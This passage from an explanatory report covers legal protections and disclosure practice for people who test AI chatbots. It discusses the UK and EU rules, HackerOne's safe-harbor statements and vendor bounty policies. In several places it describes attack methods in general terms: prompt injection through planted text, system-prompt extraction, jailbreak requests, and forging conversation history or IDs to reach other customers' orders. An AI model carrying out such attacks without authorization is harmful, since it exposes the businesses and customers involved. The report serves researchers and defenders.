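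People briefed on the plans were disappointed. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reported that the defense would cover only scanning of internet-connected systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, and they would have to be British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council. Only about 300 people, or 0.4 percent of the country's security workforce, held that accreditation at the time.

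Such a defense would do almost nothing for chatbot research. Testing a chatbot involves sending it messages rather than scanning a server, and many flaws appear only after several messages. A researcher who had to stop at the first sign of a flaw couldn't count successes and failures or show that the flaw affects another customer, which is the proof companies often want. CyberUp asked for a much broader defense. Its draft, which the UK Parliament published in January 2026, would protect actions that were necessary to detect or prevent crime or justified in the public interest.

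The government repeated its promise on December 9, 2026, when the Cabinet Office's *Security Minister issues Call to Action at a moment of “national reckoning”* (2026) announced a defense that would let "cyber security companies" test organizations without fear of prosecution. Martin's *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan* reported that the plan doesn't specify who would qualify or what conditions would apply. KBY Technologies' *National Cyber Action Plan* (2026) confirmed the same day that the bill was still unpublished. For now, British researchers have no new protection, and the May report is the best guide to what they might get.

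### When does a deadline become blackmail?

In England and Wales, section 21 of the Theft Act 1968 defines blackmail as an unwarranted demand with menaces, made with a view to gain or with intent to cause loss. The maximum sentence is 14 years. Each part of the definition matters for someone who reports a flaw.

A demand can be polite or implied. Menaces are threats of something unpleasant or harmful, serious enough to influence an ordinary person. The threatened act doesn't have to be illegal, so a threat to publish the truth can qualify. Gain and loss refer only to money or other property. The demand is unwarranted unless the person making it believes both that they have reasonable grounds for it and that the threat is a proper way to support it.

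| Message to the company | Demand | Menaces | Gain or loss | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Have you had time to look at our report?" | At most, a reply | None | None | Not blackmail |
| "We plan to publish in 60 days. Tell us if you need longer." | Arguably, a repair by that date | Arguably, bad publicity | No money for the researcher | Very unlikely to be blackmail |
| "Pay us £10,000 or we will publish." | Money | Bad publicity | £10,000 | Probably blackmail |

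By Pen Test Partners' account, its messages to Eurostar were reminders and contained no threat, so they belong in the first row.

A publication date needs more thought because it can pressure a company. The company might also lose customers because of the publicity, so a hostile lawyer could argue that the researcher intended to cause a loss. A researcher who wants the flaw repaired and follows a published 45-day or 90-day policy has a strong answer, because they can show why they thought both the request and the date were proper. They should present the date as notice, offer to discuss it and give every company the same deadline.

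Mentioning money makes reporting a flaw riskier. A researcher can safely claim a reward that the company advertises, or ask whether it has a bounty. But a security firm takes a foolish risk if it offers its paid services in the same email as a publication date, even if it would publish on that date anyway. The company may reasonably wonder whether buying the services would remove the deadline. The firm should leave out the sales pitch until the flaw is fixed, and probably afterward too.

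### Protection for researchers in Europe

Some European countries let researchers test systems without the owner's permission if they meet certain conditions. The CyberUp Campaign recommends Portugal as an example in *CyberUp Launches Report Showing UK Lagging Behind Peer Nations*. Portugal changed its cybercrime law in December 2025, and the protection took effect in April 2026.

The Portuguese law protects people who act only to find vulnerabilities and improve security. They must do no more than necessary, report the flaw immediately to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity authority, and, within ten days of the repair, delete any data they obtained. They may not seek financial gain beyond their normal professional pay. The law also rules out methods such as denial-of-service attacks, password theft and social engineering (deceiving people into giving access).

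This protection can cover a hosted customer chatbot, because the law doesn't limit it to devices the researcher owns. It is less clear how the conditions apply to chatbots. Lying to a human support agent is social engineering, but a court may or may not treat lying to a chatbot the same way. A researcher who hopes for a bounty would also want legal advice about the limit on financial gain.

Belgian law has protected researchers since 2023 if they meet certain conditions, such as reporting flaws promptly and getting the national cybersecurity center's consent before they publish. A researcher who relies on this protection therefore can't publish just because a 45-day deadline has passed.

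In July 2026, Latvia proposed a narrower protection, which *Policy Pulse* examined in detail. It would apply only to systems run by organizations that the country's cybersecurity law regulates, such as providers of essential services. Even careful researchers could lose the protection if a test placed a disproportionate burden on a system. The draft would also prohibit using a flaw to verify its impact.

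This would be a problem for chatbot researchers, since the effect of a message is often the only evidence that a flaw exists. More helpfully, the proposal would require organizations to repair reported flaws and bar them from using restrictive terms to reduce researchers' disclosure rights. A confidentiality clause with no end date, like Eurostar's, might then have little force. The proposal was still a draft when the consultation closed on August 28.

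National protections also don't shield researchers from other countries' laws. A researcher in Lisbon who tests a British company's chatbot may satisfy every condition in Portuguese law and still violate the Computer Misuse Act.

### What European firms must do with a report

The EU's NIS2 directive sets security duties for organizations in important sectors, including transport, energy, health and digital services. It generally applies to those with at least 50 employees or more than €10 million in annual turnover. The Cyber Resilience Act sets duties for manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU. Whether either law covers a chatbot depends on who provides it and how.

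| Chatbot | NIS2 | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted chatbot on the website of a shop that sells only its own goods | Usually no | No |
| Hosted chatbot on a large rail operator's website | Yes, because the operator is covered | No |
| Vendor's hosted service, used by many shops | Probably, if the vendor is large enough to count as a covered cloud provider | Usually no |
| Commercial plugin that shops install on their own servers | Depends on the maker's size and business | Yes |

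NIS2 requires covered organizations to include vulnerability handling and disclosure in their security measures. They must also report significant incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month. A researcher's report doesn't trigger these deadlines if the flaw hasn't caused an incident. The duties take effect through each country's own legislation, which many countries failed to pass by the October 2024 deadline.

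NIS2 also requires each EU country to name a public incident response team to coordinate disclosure, much as CERT/CC does in the United States. Researchers can go to this team when a company doesn't answer. The team can also negotiate a timetable and accept anonymous reports.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers servers only when they support a product. If a shop publishes a phone app that depends on the shop's own chatbot server for one of its functions, the act can cover that server as part of the app. It would normally not cover the same chatbot on an ordinary web page, even though customers face the same risk.

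Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 11, 2026. They must send a warning within 24 hours, more detail within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. *Policy Pulse* reported that the EU's reporting website would accept only these mandatory reports at launch. A plugin maker therefore has to notify the authorities only about flaws that malicious attackers have used and about certain serious security incidents, not about every flaw a researcher reports.

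Most of the act's other duties begin on December 11, 2027. Plugin makers will then need a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for reports, and must fix vulnerabilities without delay. Several of the plugin makers that Kaya's team contacted never replied. After that date, those that sell in the EU could be fined for ignoring reports. A vendor with the same flaw in a purely hosted chatbot would generally be accountable only under NIS2, if at all.

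## What does a safe-harbor policy promise, and where does it stop?

A safe-harbor policy can remove much of the legal risk of testing a chatbot, because it gives outside researchers the permission that computer crime laws require. But a company can give permission only for its own systems, and a shop's chatbot often runs on other companies' software.

HackerOne, which runs disclosure and bounty programs for other companies, has written two standard safe-harbor policies for its customers. In November 2022, it launched the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, which covers ordinary security research (HackerOne, 2022). Kayak, GitLab and Yahoo were the first to try it, according to Computer Weekly. In January 2026, HackerOne announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which covers tests of AI systems (HackerOne, 2026).

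HackerOne sells disclosure programs, bounties and AI testing, so its advice that companies adopt these two policies is partly a sales pitch. But both policies are short and public, and most of their promises are useful.

### Four promises

A company makes much the same four promises whether it adopts HackerOne's *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement* or HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*.

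| Promise | Gold Standard | AI statement |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | The company authorizes good-faith security research | The company authorizes good-faith AI research |
| No legal action | It won't sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical protections | The same |
| Terms of service | It waives any terms that conflict with good-faith research | It makes a limited exemption from terms that could interfere |
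| Claims by others | It will make known that the research was in good faith | The same, if the researcher asks and the company has the information |

The authorization matters most. If a shop promised only not to sue, a prosecutor could still argue that the researcher had no permission to test its systems. That argument is much harder to make once the shop has publicly authorized good-faith testing.

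The promise not to "report" researchers presumably refers to the police. GitHub, which hosts software code, is clearer in its safe harbor, where it promises that it will not pursue civil or criminal action or notify law enforcement over accidental or good-faith violations of its policy. HackerOne's wording about technical protections is broad enough to cover a claim under section 1201 of US copyright law. It would probably also have covered Ross Donald's bypass of Eurostar's signature check, if Eurostar had adopted either statement and put its chatbot in scope.

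The promise about terms of service applies to rules such as a ban on asking for the system prompt. HackerOne doesn't explain what makes the exemption in the AI statement "limited". Presumably, the researcher may break a rule for the test but still has to follow it the rest of the time.

In its announcement, HackerOne describes the promise about third parties' legal claims as "supporting researchers", but neither the promise nor the announcement commits the company to paying for a lawyer or covering damages. The researcher might get a letter confirming their good faith, which could help in court if the dispute is about motives.

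Neither statement gives researchers a right to publish. The Gold Standard protects people who make a good-faith effort to follow the program's guidelines, which may require confidentiality. A researcher could therefore be firmly protected for running a test and still face a dispute over publishing an article about it.

### What the AI statement adds

The Gold Standard defines good-faith research in almost the same way as the US Justice Department's policy for prosecutors, so the researcher has to be looking for a security flaw. The AI statement also covers tests for a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". That would clearly include checking whether a bank's chatbot gives worse advice to customers with foreign names.

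HackerOne asked the Justice Department to explain how the department's policy applied to AI. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy's wording "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". She argued that without further guidance, companies should set out protections themselves.

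The AI statement also drops the Gold Standard's requirement that a researcher access the computer "solely" for good-faith testing. That requirement could cause trouble for people who come across a chatbot while using a company's website, as Donald did with Eurostar's and as many people who report chatbot flaws probably do.

HackerOne gives examples of conduct that may not count as good faith:

- withholding findings until the company pays
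- damaging systems unnecessarily or taking sensitive data
- copying an AI system to build a competing product

The last example would make it hard for a competitor to use the statement to defend extracting a rival's system prompt, which OpenEvidence accused Pathway Medical of doing.

The AI statement is narrower than the Gold Standard in two respects. It protects research that is "reported to us", so it is unclear whether it covers a researcher who tests a chatbot and finds nothing. Suing over that would embarrass a company, but the researcher can avoid any doubt by sending a two-line report. The AI statement also requires the results to mainly benefit the tested system or its users, whereas the older Gold Standard accepts research that benefits a whole class of similar systems. A researcher comparing 20 shops' chatbots for a paper would fit the Gold Standard better.

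According to HackerOne's guidance, adopting either statement doesn't change a program's scope. If a shop's program lists only its website and phone app, the shop still has to add its chatbot to bring it into scope.

### Default protection, shared judgment and no withdrawal

In the same guidance, HackerOne sets out three principles that go beyond the promise not to sue. They date from its 2022 guidance, and HackerOne now applies them to both statements.

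Safe-harbor protection should apply by default to all good-faith research. Some companies offer it only to people who accept certain terms, often on the form for submitting a report. Suppose a researcher tests a chatbot on Monday by editing its conversation history, then accepts the terms on Friday when she sends her report. If protection began only when she accepted, it might not cover Monday's test, even though she needs protection for that test.

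The company should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith. If the two sides disagree, HackerOne wants them to try to agree and, failing that, to consult accepted practices and standards. This is fairer than letting one side judge the dispute, but HackerOne doesn't name anyone to make the final decision.

A company also shouldn't withdraw protection retroactively. If it closes its program the day after an embarrassing report, research done before the closure should remain protected. This doesn't apply where there is clear evidence of bad faith, because the safe harbor never covered that research.

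These principles appear in HackerOne's guidance, not in the statements that companies adopt. Both statements apply "while this program is active", so a company's lawyer might argue that the promise ends when the program does. HackerOne clearly intends otherwise, but a court would probably look first at what the company published. Researchers should therefore save a dated copy of the policy before they start testing.

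### How many programs have adopted the statements?

Nobody has published a count of programs that use the AI statement. The only figure for the Gold Standard comes from pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), which found it in 171 (29 percent) of the 590 HackerOne programs visible to one researcher account. Pwnkit is an automated tool for finding security flaws, and its makers did the count.

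That figure is rough. The makers keep their raw data private, and their page is dated May 6 but describes a rule change on May 11, so they must have revised it or misdated something. They also assume that the other 419 programs protect researchers less, without assessing those programs' own legal terms. Some of those terms may be just as protective, and some programs may have no safe harbor at all.

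The share of HackerOne programs with the Gold Standard safe harbor will probably rise, because HackerOne now turns it on by default for new programs, but companies have to opt in to the AI statement. Companies may have a practical reason to adopt a safe harbor, since Transluce may give no advance warning to developers without one.

Pwnkit's makers also searched the policies for rules on automated testing. They found that 131 programs prohibited it, 198 discouraged or restricted it, and only two expressly allowed it. Searching for words such as "scanner" will misclassify some policies, but the counts give researchers good reason to check a program's guidelines before scripting repeated attempts at an attack.

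### The rules at Anthropic, OpenAI and IBM

Large companies often write their own safe harbors. IBM (2025) borrows much of the Gold Standard's wording and adds conditions. Anthropic's May 2026 bounty rules contain almost the same safe-harbor clause as its February 2025 *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. The OpenAI terms in the table date from 2024, so details may have changed.

| Company | Proof | Publication | Legal protection |
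|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The minimum that reasonably proves the flaw | After written confirmation from Anthropic | No legal action, if Anthropic decides that the researcher acted in good faith |
| OpenAI | Tests on the researcher's own accounts, stopping if other people's data appears | After OpenAI's permission, which it aims to give within 90 days | Authorization and a safe harbor that includes research on model behavior |
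| IBM | Only enough to confirm the flaw, then stop | After a reasonable time set by IBM, preferably at least 30 days after a public fix | Authorization, a waiver of conflicting terms, no legal action, and confirmation to third parties |

All three companies keep control over when a researcher may publish, and none sets a final date. OpenAI's 90 days is a target. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish, but under its rules they would have to keep waiting if it never sent the written confirmation. Under CERT/CC's policy, by contrast, a company's silence doesn't delay publication.

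Anthropic promises never to restrict researchers' reports of similar flaws to other companies, but the non-disclosure agreement for OpenAI's biological bounty doesn't allow such reports.

Limits on how far a researcher may go to prove a flaw suit ordinary web flaws better than chatbot attacks, which may work only some of the time. IBM requires researchers to stop once they have established that a flaw exists. If a planted instruction works on the third try, a strict reading would bar the researcher from trying it 17 more times to estimate its success rate. Anthropic's phrase "reasonably prove" leaves more room for repeated tests. Under either policy, the researcher can report the first success and ask permission to continue.

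Anthropic offers the weakest legal protection of the three. It reserves the "sole determination" of good faith, contrary to HackerOne's principles, although it generally presumes good faith if researchers follow its rules. It doesn't expressly authorize the research or waive its terms of service. It also requires researchers to comply with all applicable laws, which is awkward because a safe harbor is most useful when the law is unclear, and lawyers disagree about whether prompt injection is legal.

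Setting a publication deadline could also conflict with Anthropic's requirement that reports be "unconditional" and free of threats. A researcher who politely gives notice of a 45-day deadline probably meets this requirement, but Anthropic would decide.

Anthropic's safe harbor covers research "in accordance with this Policy", but the company takes jailbreak reports through a separate channel, so the safe harbor may not protect researchers who find jailbreaks. OpenAI explicitly extended its safe harbor to research on model issues. Its newer Safety Bug Bounty follows the same rules with some additions, according to SecurityWeek.

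IBM declares that good-faith research "shall not be considered a data breach", but it may not be able to keep that promise. If a tester sees customers' records, regulators will apply privacy law to what happened, regardless of how IBM describes the research. HackerOne more realistically claims only that authorization may help to distinguish research from a reportable breach.

### Lawsuits and suspended accounts

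An AI company can stop a researcher's work by closing their account, without going to court. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed both a legal safe harbor, which would protect researchers from lawsuits, and a technical safe harbor, which would protect their accounts.

Researchers examined the policies of seven AI developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The companies' terms generally prohibited tests that reveal a model's worst behavior, such as jailbreaks. Most safe harbors covered only traditional security flaws, such as unauthorized access to an account. Only Google and Inflection gave users any reason when they enforced their rules, and the researchers found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

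The team knew of accounts suspended during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most details to protect the people involved, so outsiders can't check what those people were doing when they lost access. The clearest case is the artist Reid Southen's. He helped show that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", and Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds can soon cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and Midjourney's bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to start again. Southen is one of the paper's authors, so the paper isn't a neutral source on his case, but Midjourney's terms at the time did threaten users with legal action over copyright.

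This is good evidence that suspensions happened, but not of how often. Much of the paper's evidence about deterrence comes from informal conversations among researchers who went ahead with their tests. Those conversations didn't include people who gave up for fear of losing an account, so the evidence may understate the problem. Some who went ahead may also have chosen milder attacks to avoid trouble, and so missed the most serious flaws.

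The proposed legal safe harbor resembles HackerOne's statements. The company would authorize good-faith research, waive terms that conflict with that research, and give up copyright claims against researchers for bypassing its protections. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would confirm that the researcher had acted in good faith. The company could not be the final judge of whether research was done in good faith.

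The team suggested two ways to provide the technical safe harbor. A university or another trusted organization could vet researchers in advance and give them access through its own account, taking responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan had already acted as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. Alternatively, the AI company could run a transparent appeals process for suspensions, preferably with independent reviewers, and restore the account of anyone who had been doing genuine research.

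Companies may worry that bad actors would claim the same protection. Someone might ask a model how to make a poison and, when caught, claim to have been testing its safeguards. Under the paper's proposal, protection would depend on what people do, not on what they call themselves. This person would qualify only by showing that they had obeyed the law, avoided harm and promptly reported what they found.

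In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) add that foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway, and conclude that safety testing creates no additional risk. This conclusion goes too far, because a published jailbreak can help someone who would never have discovered it alone.

Basing protection on a researcher's conduct works well for lawsuits, because a company can read the researcher's report before deciding whether to sue. It works less well for account suspensions, because when someone asks a chatbot for a poison recipe, the company may have to act before there is a report to read. Vetting researchers in advance solves this but favors people with the right connections. An appeals process lets anyone apply for protection, but their account may stay closed while they wait. Companies would do best to offer both vetting and appeals, and to set a deadline of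 a few days for deciding appeals.

OpenAI runs its own network of vetted testers, but it chooses the members and commissions their work, and some may take part for as little as five to ten hours a year, CyberScoop reported. The network therefore lacks the independence from the company called for in the paper.

The campaign has had some effect. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the paper, and more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea. But according to Klyman and colleagues, by June 2024 several companies had indicated they wouldn't change their policies until a government made them. In its May 2026 rules, Anthropic still reserved the final decision on whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

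HackerOne's AI statement provides most of the proposed legal protection but doesn't mention accounts. A company that has exempted a researcher from its terms shouldn't suspend them for breaking those terms. However, an automated filter that blocks suspicious users won't account for the exemption unless someone configures it to.

### A shop that doesn't own its chatbot

Suppose the bicycle shop described earlier adopts the AI statement and adds its chatbot to the program's scope. The shop wrote only the system prompt and the order lookup, and neither its vendor nor the model developer offers a safe harbor.

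The shop's statement covers an AI system "owned or controlled" by the shop. A researcher can safely ask for the system prompt, or open two accounts and try to read one account's order from the other. Her messages pass through the vendor's server, but she is using the chat window as the vendor intended, and the order lookup she is testing belongs to the shop.

She should not forge the conversation history or change its ID without the vendor's permission. The bicycle shop can change the chatbot's greeting and switch it off, but other shops share the vendor's server. A different ID could open a conversation with one of their customers, which the bicycle shop can't authorize. HackerOne warns in both statements that third parties are not bound.

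Jailbreaks are less clear. The researcher may never have accepted the model developer's terms, but the shop or its vendor presumably has. If she sends 300 requests for explosives through the chatbot, the developer will see them coming from its customer's account and might suspend that account. The shop could then lose its chatbot, and if the account belongs to the vendor, all the vendor's other clients could lose theirs too. The researcher should first agree with the shop on a small number of harmless test prompts.

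If a researcher testing a shop's chatbot goes beyond the shop's own systems, the vendor whose server she reaches could sue her for unauthorized access. The model developer could make a similar claim if she got past its protections. A customer whose order she opened hasn't promised not to sue her either. The shop would confirm her good faith if she asked, but this would do little to answer the vendor's complaint that she had no permission to test its server.

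The shop's promise doesn't bind prosecutors, because the shop can promise only what it will do itself. Prosecutors don't need a complaint from the shop, since they could learn about the test from the vendor or from the researcher's own article. As Longpre and colleagues point out, a company's safe harbor protects researchers from civil liability, not criminal liability. The shop's permission would still be strong evidence in her favor in a case about the order lookup, but it would not help in a case about the vendor's server or about content that is illegal to generate for any purpose. The Justice Department's policy might still protect her from a federal hacking charge.

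Before it adopts the statement, the shop can close much of this gap by asking the vendor to agree in writing to the same promises. It could make this a condition of renewing the contract. A small shop has little bargaining power, but a vendor that wants to know about flaws in its product has good reason to agree.

The shop should also be careful when it forwards a report. Before GitHub shares a researcher's findings with a third party, it notifies the researcher and gets the third party to promise not to take legal action. It shares the researcher's name only with the researcher's written permission. The bicycle shop could do the same with one email to its vendor. If the vendor refuses to promise anything, the shop should say so in its policy, so that researchers know to test the order lookup but not the vendor's server.

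## Why do some companies answer with silence, accusations or threats?

A company can publish a generous safe harbor and still ignore a report or threaten the person who sent it, because the lawyers who write the policy rarely handle the reports. Most bad replies seem to have ordinary causes. The report gets lost, an employee mistakes it for extortion, or a brand-protection contractor acts without asking the engineers. Companies and researchers also disagree about which flaws matter, and in 2026 many programs received more reports than their staff could read. The evidence for most of these causes comes from individual cases, so we can't use it to estimate how common each one is.

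### Reports that reach nobody

Eurostar overlooked a report in its old inbox while it moved to an outsourced system. This can happen without anyone deciding to ignore the report. Older messages can be left behind when the employee who checked the inbox leaves, or when a contractor takes over the program and starts with an empty queue.

Many companies have no inbox for vulnerability reports. This Week in Security found that about a third of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, have no disclosure policy, bug bounty or email address for reporting security flaws. US federal agencies have less excuse for lacking a contact, because CISA requires them to publish one for each .gov domain.

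Some silence is probably deliberate. *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which established security experts emailed 75 makers of consumer electronics and software to ask for permission to test a product. When a company didn't answer, the team sent a letter by courier to its top lawyer. Only 30 companies responded. Spam filters can't catch a couriered letter, so some of the other 45 companies presumably read theirs and chose not to reply. Companies may answer reports of actual flaws more often, because a request for permission is easier to ignore.

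A company can check for accidental silence by sending a monthly test report to its own security address from an outside account. If nobody answers within a week, real reports are probably going unanswered too.

### Reports that look like extortion

In October 2022, students in Malta emailed the makers of FreeHour, a student timetable app, about flaws they had found. They allowed 90 days before disclosure and asked whether they might qualify for a bounty. According to Disclose.io's *Research Threats*, a database of legal threats against researchers, FreeHour's founder asked the data protection regulator and the police cybercrime unit for advice. The company later said it went to the police on legal advice, because of "the mention of payment", the 90-day limit and changes to the app's front end.

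Police searched three students' homes, arrested and strip-searched them, and took their equipment. MaltaToday's *Cabinet to discuss presidential pardon for student ethical hackers* reports that police later charged three students and a lecturer over unauthorized access. All four received a presidential pardon. The government announced it on July 1, 2025, according to The Malta Independent's *Students, lecturer accused of ethical hacking granted presidential pardon* (2025).

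Someone who has never seen a disclosure email can easily read a deadline and a question about money as a demand to pay by a certain date, even though 90-day deadlines are standard and many companies pay bounties. The suspicion is understandable, but a founder who is unsure what an email means can also write back and ask.

To help tell an honest researcher from an extortionist, a company can ask whether the sender will keep to the same disclosure date if it pays nothing. An honest researcher will, since the date never depended on money. The first message can also help, because a genuine report normally includes the steps to reproduce the flaw, whereas an extortionist has a reason to hold back the details until somebody pays. Neither test is perfect, but both are much quicker than a police investigation.

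### The copyright complaint about Burger King

In September 2025, two researchers who call themselves BobDaHacker and BobTheShoplifter published a post titled "We Hacked Burger King". It described flaws in the "assistant" platform of Restaurant Brands International, which owns Burger King, Tim Hortons and Popeyes. The platform runs drive-through screens and other systems in the company's restaurants. It isn't a customer chatbot, but it stored recordings of customers talking to staff at the drive-through. The researchers wrote that AI analyzed these recordings, in a passage that survives in Security Boulevard's *Burger King’s ‘Very Bad’ Bugs Leaked Your Data, Claim Gagged Hackers* (2025).

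CISA's advisory *Restaurant Brands International assistant platform multiple vulnerabilities* (October 31, 2025) lists at least six of the flaws with CVE numbers. Anyone could create an account, and a single request could then turn it into an administrator's account for the whole platform. CISA rated the severity of the second of these flaws 9.9 out of 10 and that of the exposed recordings 5.0.

The researchers said they told the company within an hour of finding the flaws and kept no customer data. They also said the company fixed everything the same day, and their post called its response time "impressive". They took the post down less than two days after publishing it because of a complaint from Cyble, a contractor.

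Cyble filed its complaint under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which lets copyright owners ask websites to remove copied material. In a statement quoted by CISA, the researchers described Cyble as acting for Burger King. They said the complaint alleged trademark infringement and claimed that the post "promotes illegal activity and spreads false information". None of these allegations is about copying, so unless the full notice contained something more, Cyble used a copyright procedure for a different kind of grievance.

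BeyondMachines reports that Restaurant Brands International never acknowledged the researchers or commented officially on the flaws. The company could fairly have objected to the testing, since the researchers evidently gave themselves administrator powers on a live system, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that they had permission. But that would not make their post false. Some coverage also went further than the evidence. In *Security Leaders Discuss Restaurant Brands International’s Vulnerabilities*, Alger (2025) writes that the company threatened legal action, but the researchers' statement mentions only the contractor's complaint.

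The quick repair suggests the engineers took the report seriously. The complaint may well have come from a separate group that looks for brand misuse and didn't know about the report. Similarly, in 2023 Rapid7, a security company working for Ford, told the researcher Ben Sadeghipour that he was "operating illegally" because of a YouTube video about Ford. He refused to remove it straight away. A company that hires a contractor to find scams using its name should have its own security team approve any complaint about a security researcher.

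### Microsoft's mention of the police

A public statement can sound like a threat even if the company has no plan to sue. In May 2026, a researcher known as Nightmare Eclipse published several unpatched Windows flaws, with code to exploit them. The researcher claimed to have reported the flaws first and alleged that Microsoft had deleted the account used for reporting. Microsoft said the researcher had published the flaws without proper coordination, accused the researcher of enabling crime, and mentioned its Digital Crimes Unit and possible police action. After an outcry, it clarified that it would not pursue people for conducting or publishing security research.

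*Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure* (Simpson, 2026) argues that Microsoft should have drawn that line from the start. That seems right, although Microsoft did have grounds for complaint, because working attack code for an unpatched flaw puts customers at risk, whatever happened to the reporting account. Microsoft could have made this point without mentioning the police.

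### OpenAI's hacking claim against The New York Times

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. Its evidence included examples of an OpenAI model reproducing long passages from its articles almost word for word. In February 2024, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case, and its lawyers wrote in the filing that the Times had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". They said the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts and deceptive prompts that broke the terms of use, and had exploited a bug that OpenAI was working to fix.

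The Times's lawyer, Ian Crosby, replied that the newspaper had simply used OpenAI's products to look for evidence that they copied its work. The filing was about copyright claims, so the court did not have to decide whether "hack" was the right word.

The Times was suing OpenAI and had not sent it a vulnerability report. A researcher who reports a flaw gives the company the prompts so it can fix the flaw, but the Times wanted evidence of past copying and compensation for it. OpenAI had complained in January 2024 that the Times mentioned such copying during negotiations but repeatedly refused to share examples. As the defendant, OpenAI also had a reason to make the evidence look contrived.

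The case is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI treats people who report flaws, especially because it extended its safe harbor to research on model behavior. But it shows how a company's lawyers may describe persistent prompting when a lot of money is at stake. A researcher who ran the same prompts to study how models memorize text might reasonably worry about being accused of a "hack".

### Disagreements about severity

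A researcher may feel brushed off by a company that did read the report but applied a narrow rule. These rules differ, so one company could reward a finding that another rejects. In May 2026, GitHub said it generally treats prompt injection as the user's responsibility if the user chose to give the malicious material to an AI tool. OpenAI's safety bounty, by contrast, pays for some attacks in which planted text hijacks a user's agent.

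GitHub's rule makes some sense for programmers, who should know that a stranger's code may be hostile. It would be a poor rule for a shop's chatbot, because a customer who uploads a used bicycle's service record can't see any instructions hidden in it and so hasn't really agreed to trust them.

GitHub also calls a report incomplete if it describes what a flaw "could lead to" without demonstrating it. This rule keeps out speculation, but a careful researcher may have no safe way to get the proof, as with Eurostar's ID flaw. A company that rejects a report for this reason should say which step it found unconvincing, so that the researcher can provide better evidence or accept the decision.

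### Too many reports

Language models have made it easy to write a convincing vulnerability report, but an analyst still has to check it. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) gives one expert's estimates of the effect. A popular open-source project used to receive two or three reports a week, and some now receive hundreds at once. If each takes two to eight hours to review, a batch of 100 would take one person five to 20 working weeks.

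The best-known bounty to end because of invalid reports was the one for curl, a free data-transfer program built into many devices. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, estimated that fewer than 5 percent of the reports it received in 2025 were legitimate. He ended the bounty on February 1, 2026.

Valid reports have increased too, at least in some programs. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) describes what happened at curl after its bounty ended. *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis*, by HackerOne co-founder Rice, gives figures for that company, and Bugcrowd has published some of its own. GitHub has described the trend without giving figures.

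| Recipient | Change in volume | Valid reports |
|---|---|---|
| curl | About double the 2025 rate by April 2026 | 15 to 16 percent, up from less than 5 percent |
| HackerOne | Up 76 percent in the year to March 2026, to 46,947 a month | Steady at about 25 percent |
| Bugcrowd | Triage queue up 334 percent in three weeks in early 2026 | Very few among the added reports |
| GitHub | Up significantly, with no figure | Also up, with no figure |

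Curl received twice as many reports and three times the share were valid, which means at least six times as many real vulnerabilities. HackerOne's figures imply about 11,700 valid reports in March 2026, compared with about 6,700 a year earlier. Its customers fixed only 19 percent more flaws than the year before, so their backlog grew. Bugcrowd's experience was much worse, but its figure covers a short surge in reports awaiting review. Both companies sell help with triage and benefit if customers worry about volume, while Stenberg sells no such service.

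Reports to curl improved after the project ended its bounty. Removing the money probably discouraged people from sending junk, but the project also changed reporting platforms twice in early 2026, and AI tools were improving quickly, so the effect of ending the bounty alone is unclear. According to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary*, curl was receiving more than one report a day in May, four to five times the 2024 rate.

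Good reports can also exhaust a small team. In July 2026, curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the whole month. Stenberg called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while, though he could not yet tell whether attackers had benefited. In October, the project prepared a release that fixed 22 vulnerabilities, one of which was only its third high-severity vulnerability since 2021. A shop whose chatbot can read customers' orders shouldn't stop accepting reports for a month. But curl announced the pause in advance and told people when they could submit reports again, which many companies fail to do.

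GitHub (2026) kept its bounty but restructured it for reports made from July 27. Its public program now pays a fixed $250 for a low-severity flaw, $2,000 for medium, $5,000 for high and $10,000 for critical. An invitation-only program pays $1,000, $7,500, $20,000 and at least $30,000 for the same levels. Researchers can qualify for it with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. Newcomers to the public program can submit up to four reports to establish a record of good work.

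Some programs are stricter. Since February 19, researchers without a record can't report to the Node.js software project through HackerOne and have to contact its security team on Slack (Node.js, *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*, 2026). Bugcrowd suspends people for 30 days after ten consecutive invalid reports.

Limits based on reputation suit GitHub better than a shop. Someone who notices a chatbot flaw while buying shoes may never have reported anything before, and may give up if asked to build a reputation first. None of these organizations counts chatbot reports separately, so it is unclear whether ordinary deployers get too many reports. A shop that does can start by requiring each report to include steps that its staff can repeat, which will stop a lot of junk without turning away newcomers.

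### Do threats deter researchers?

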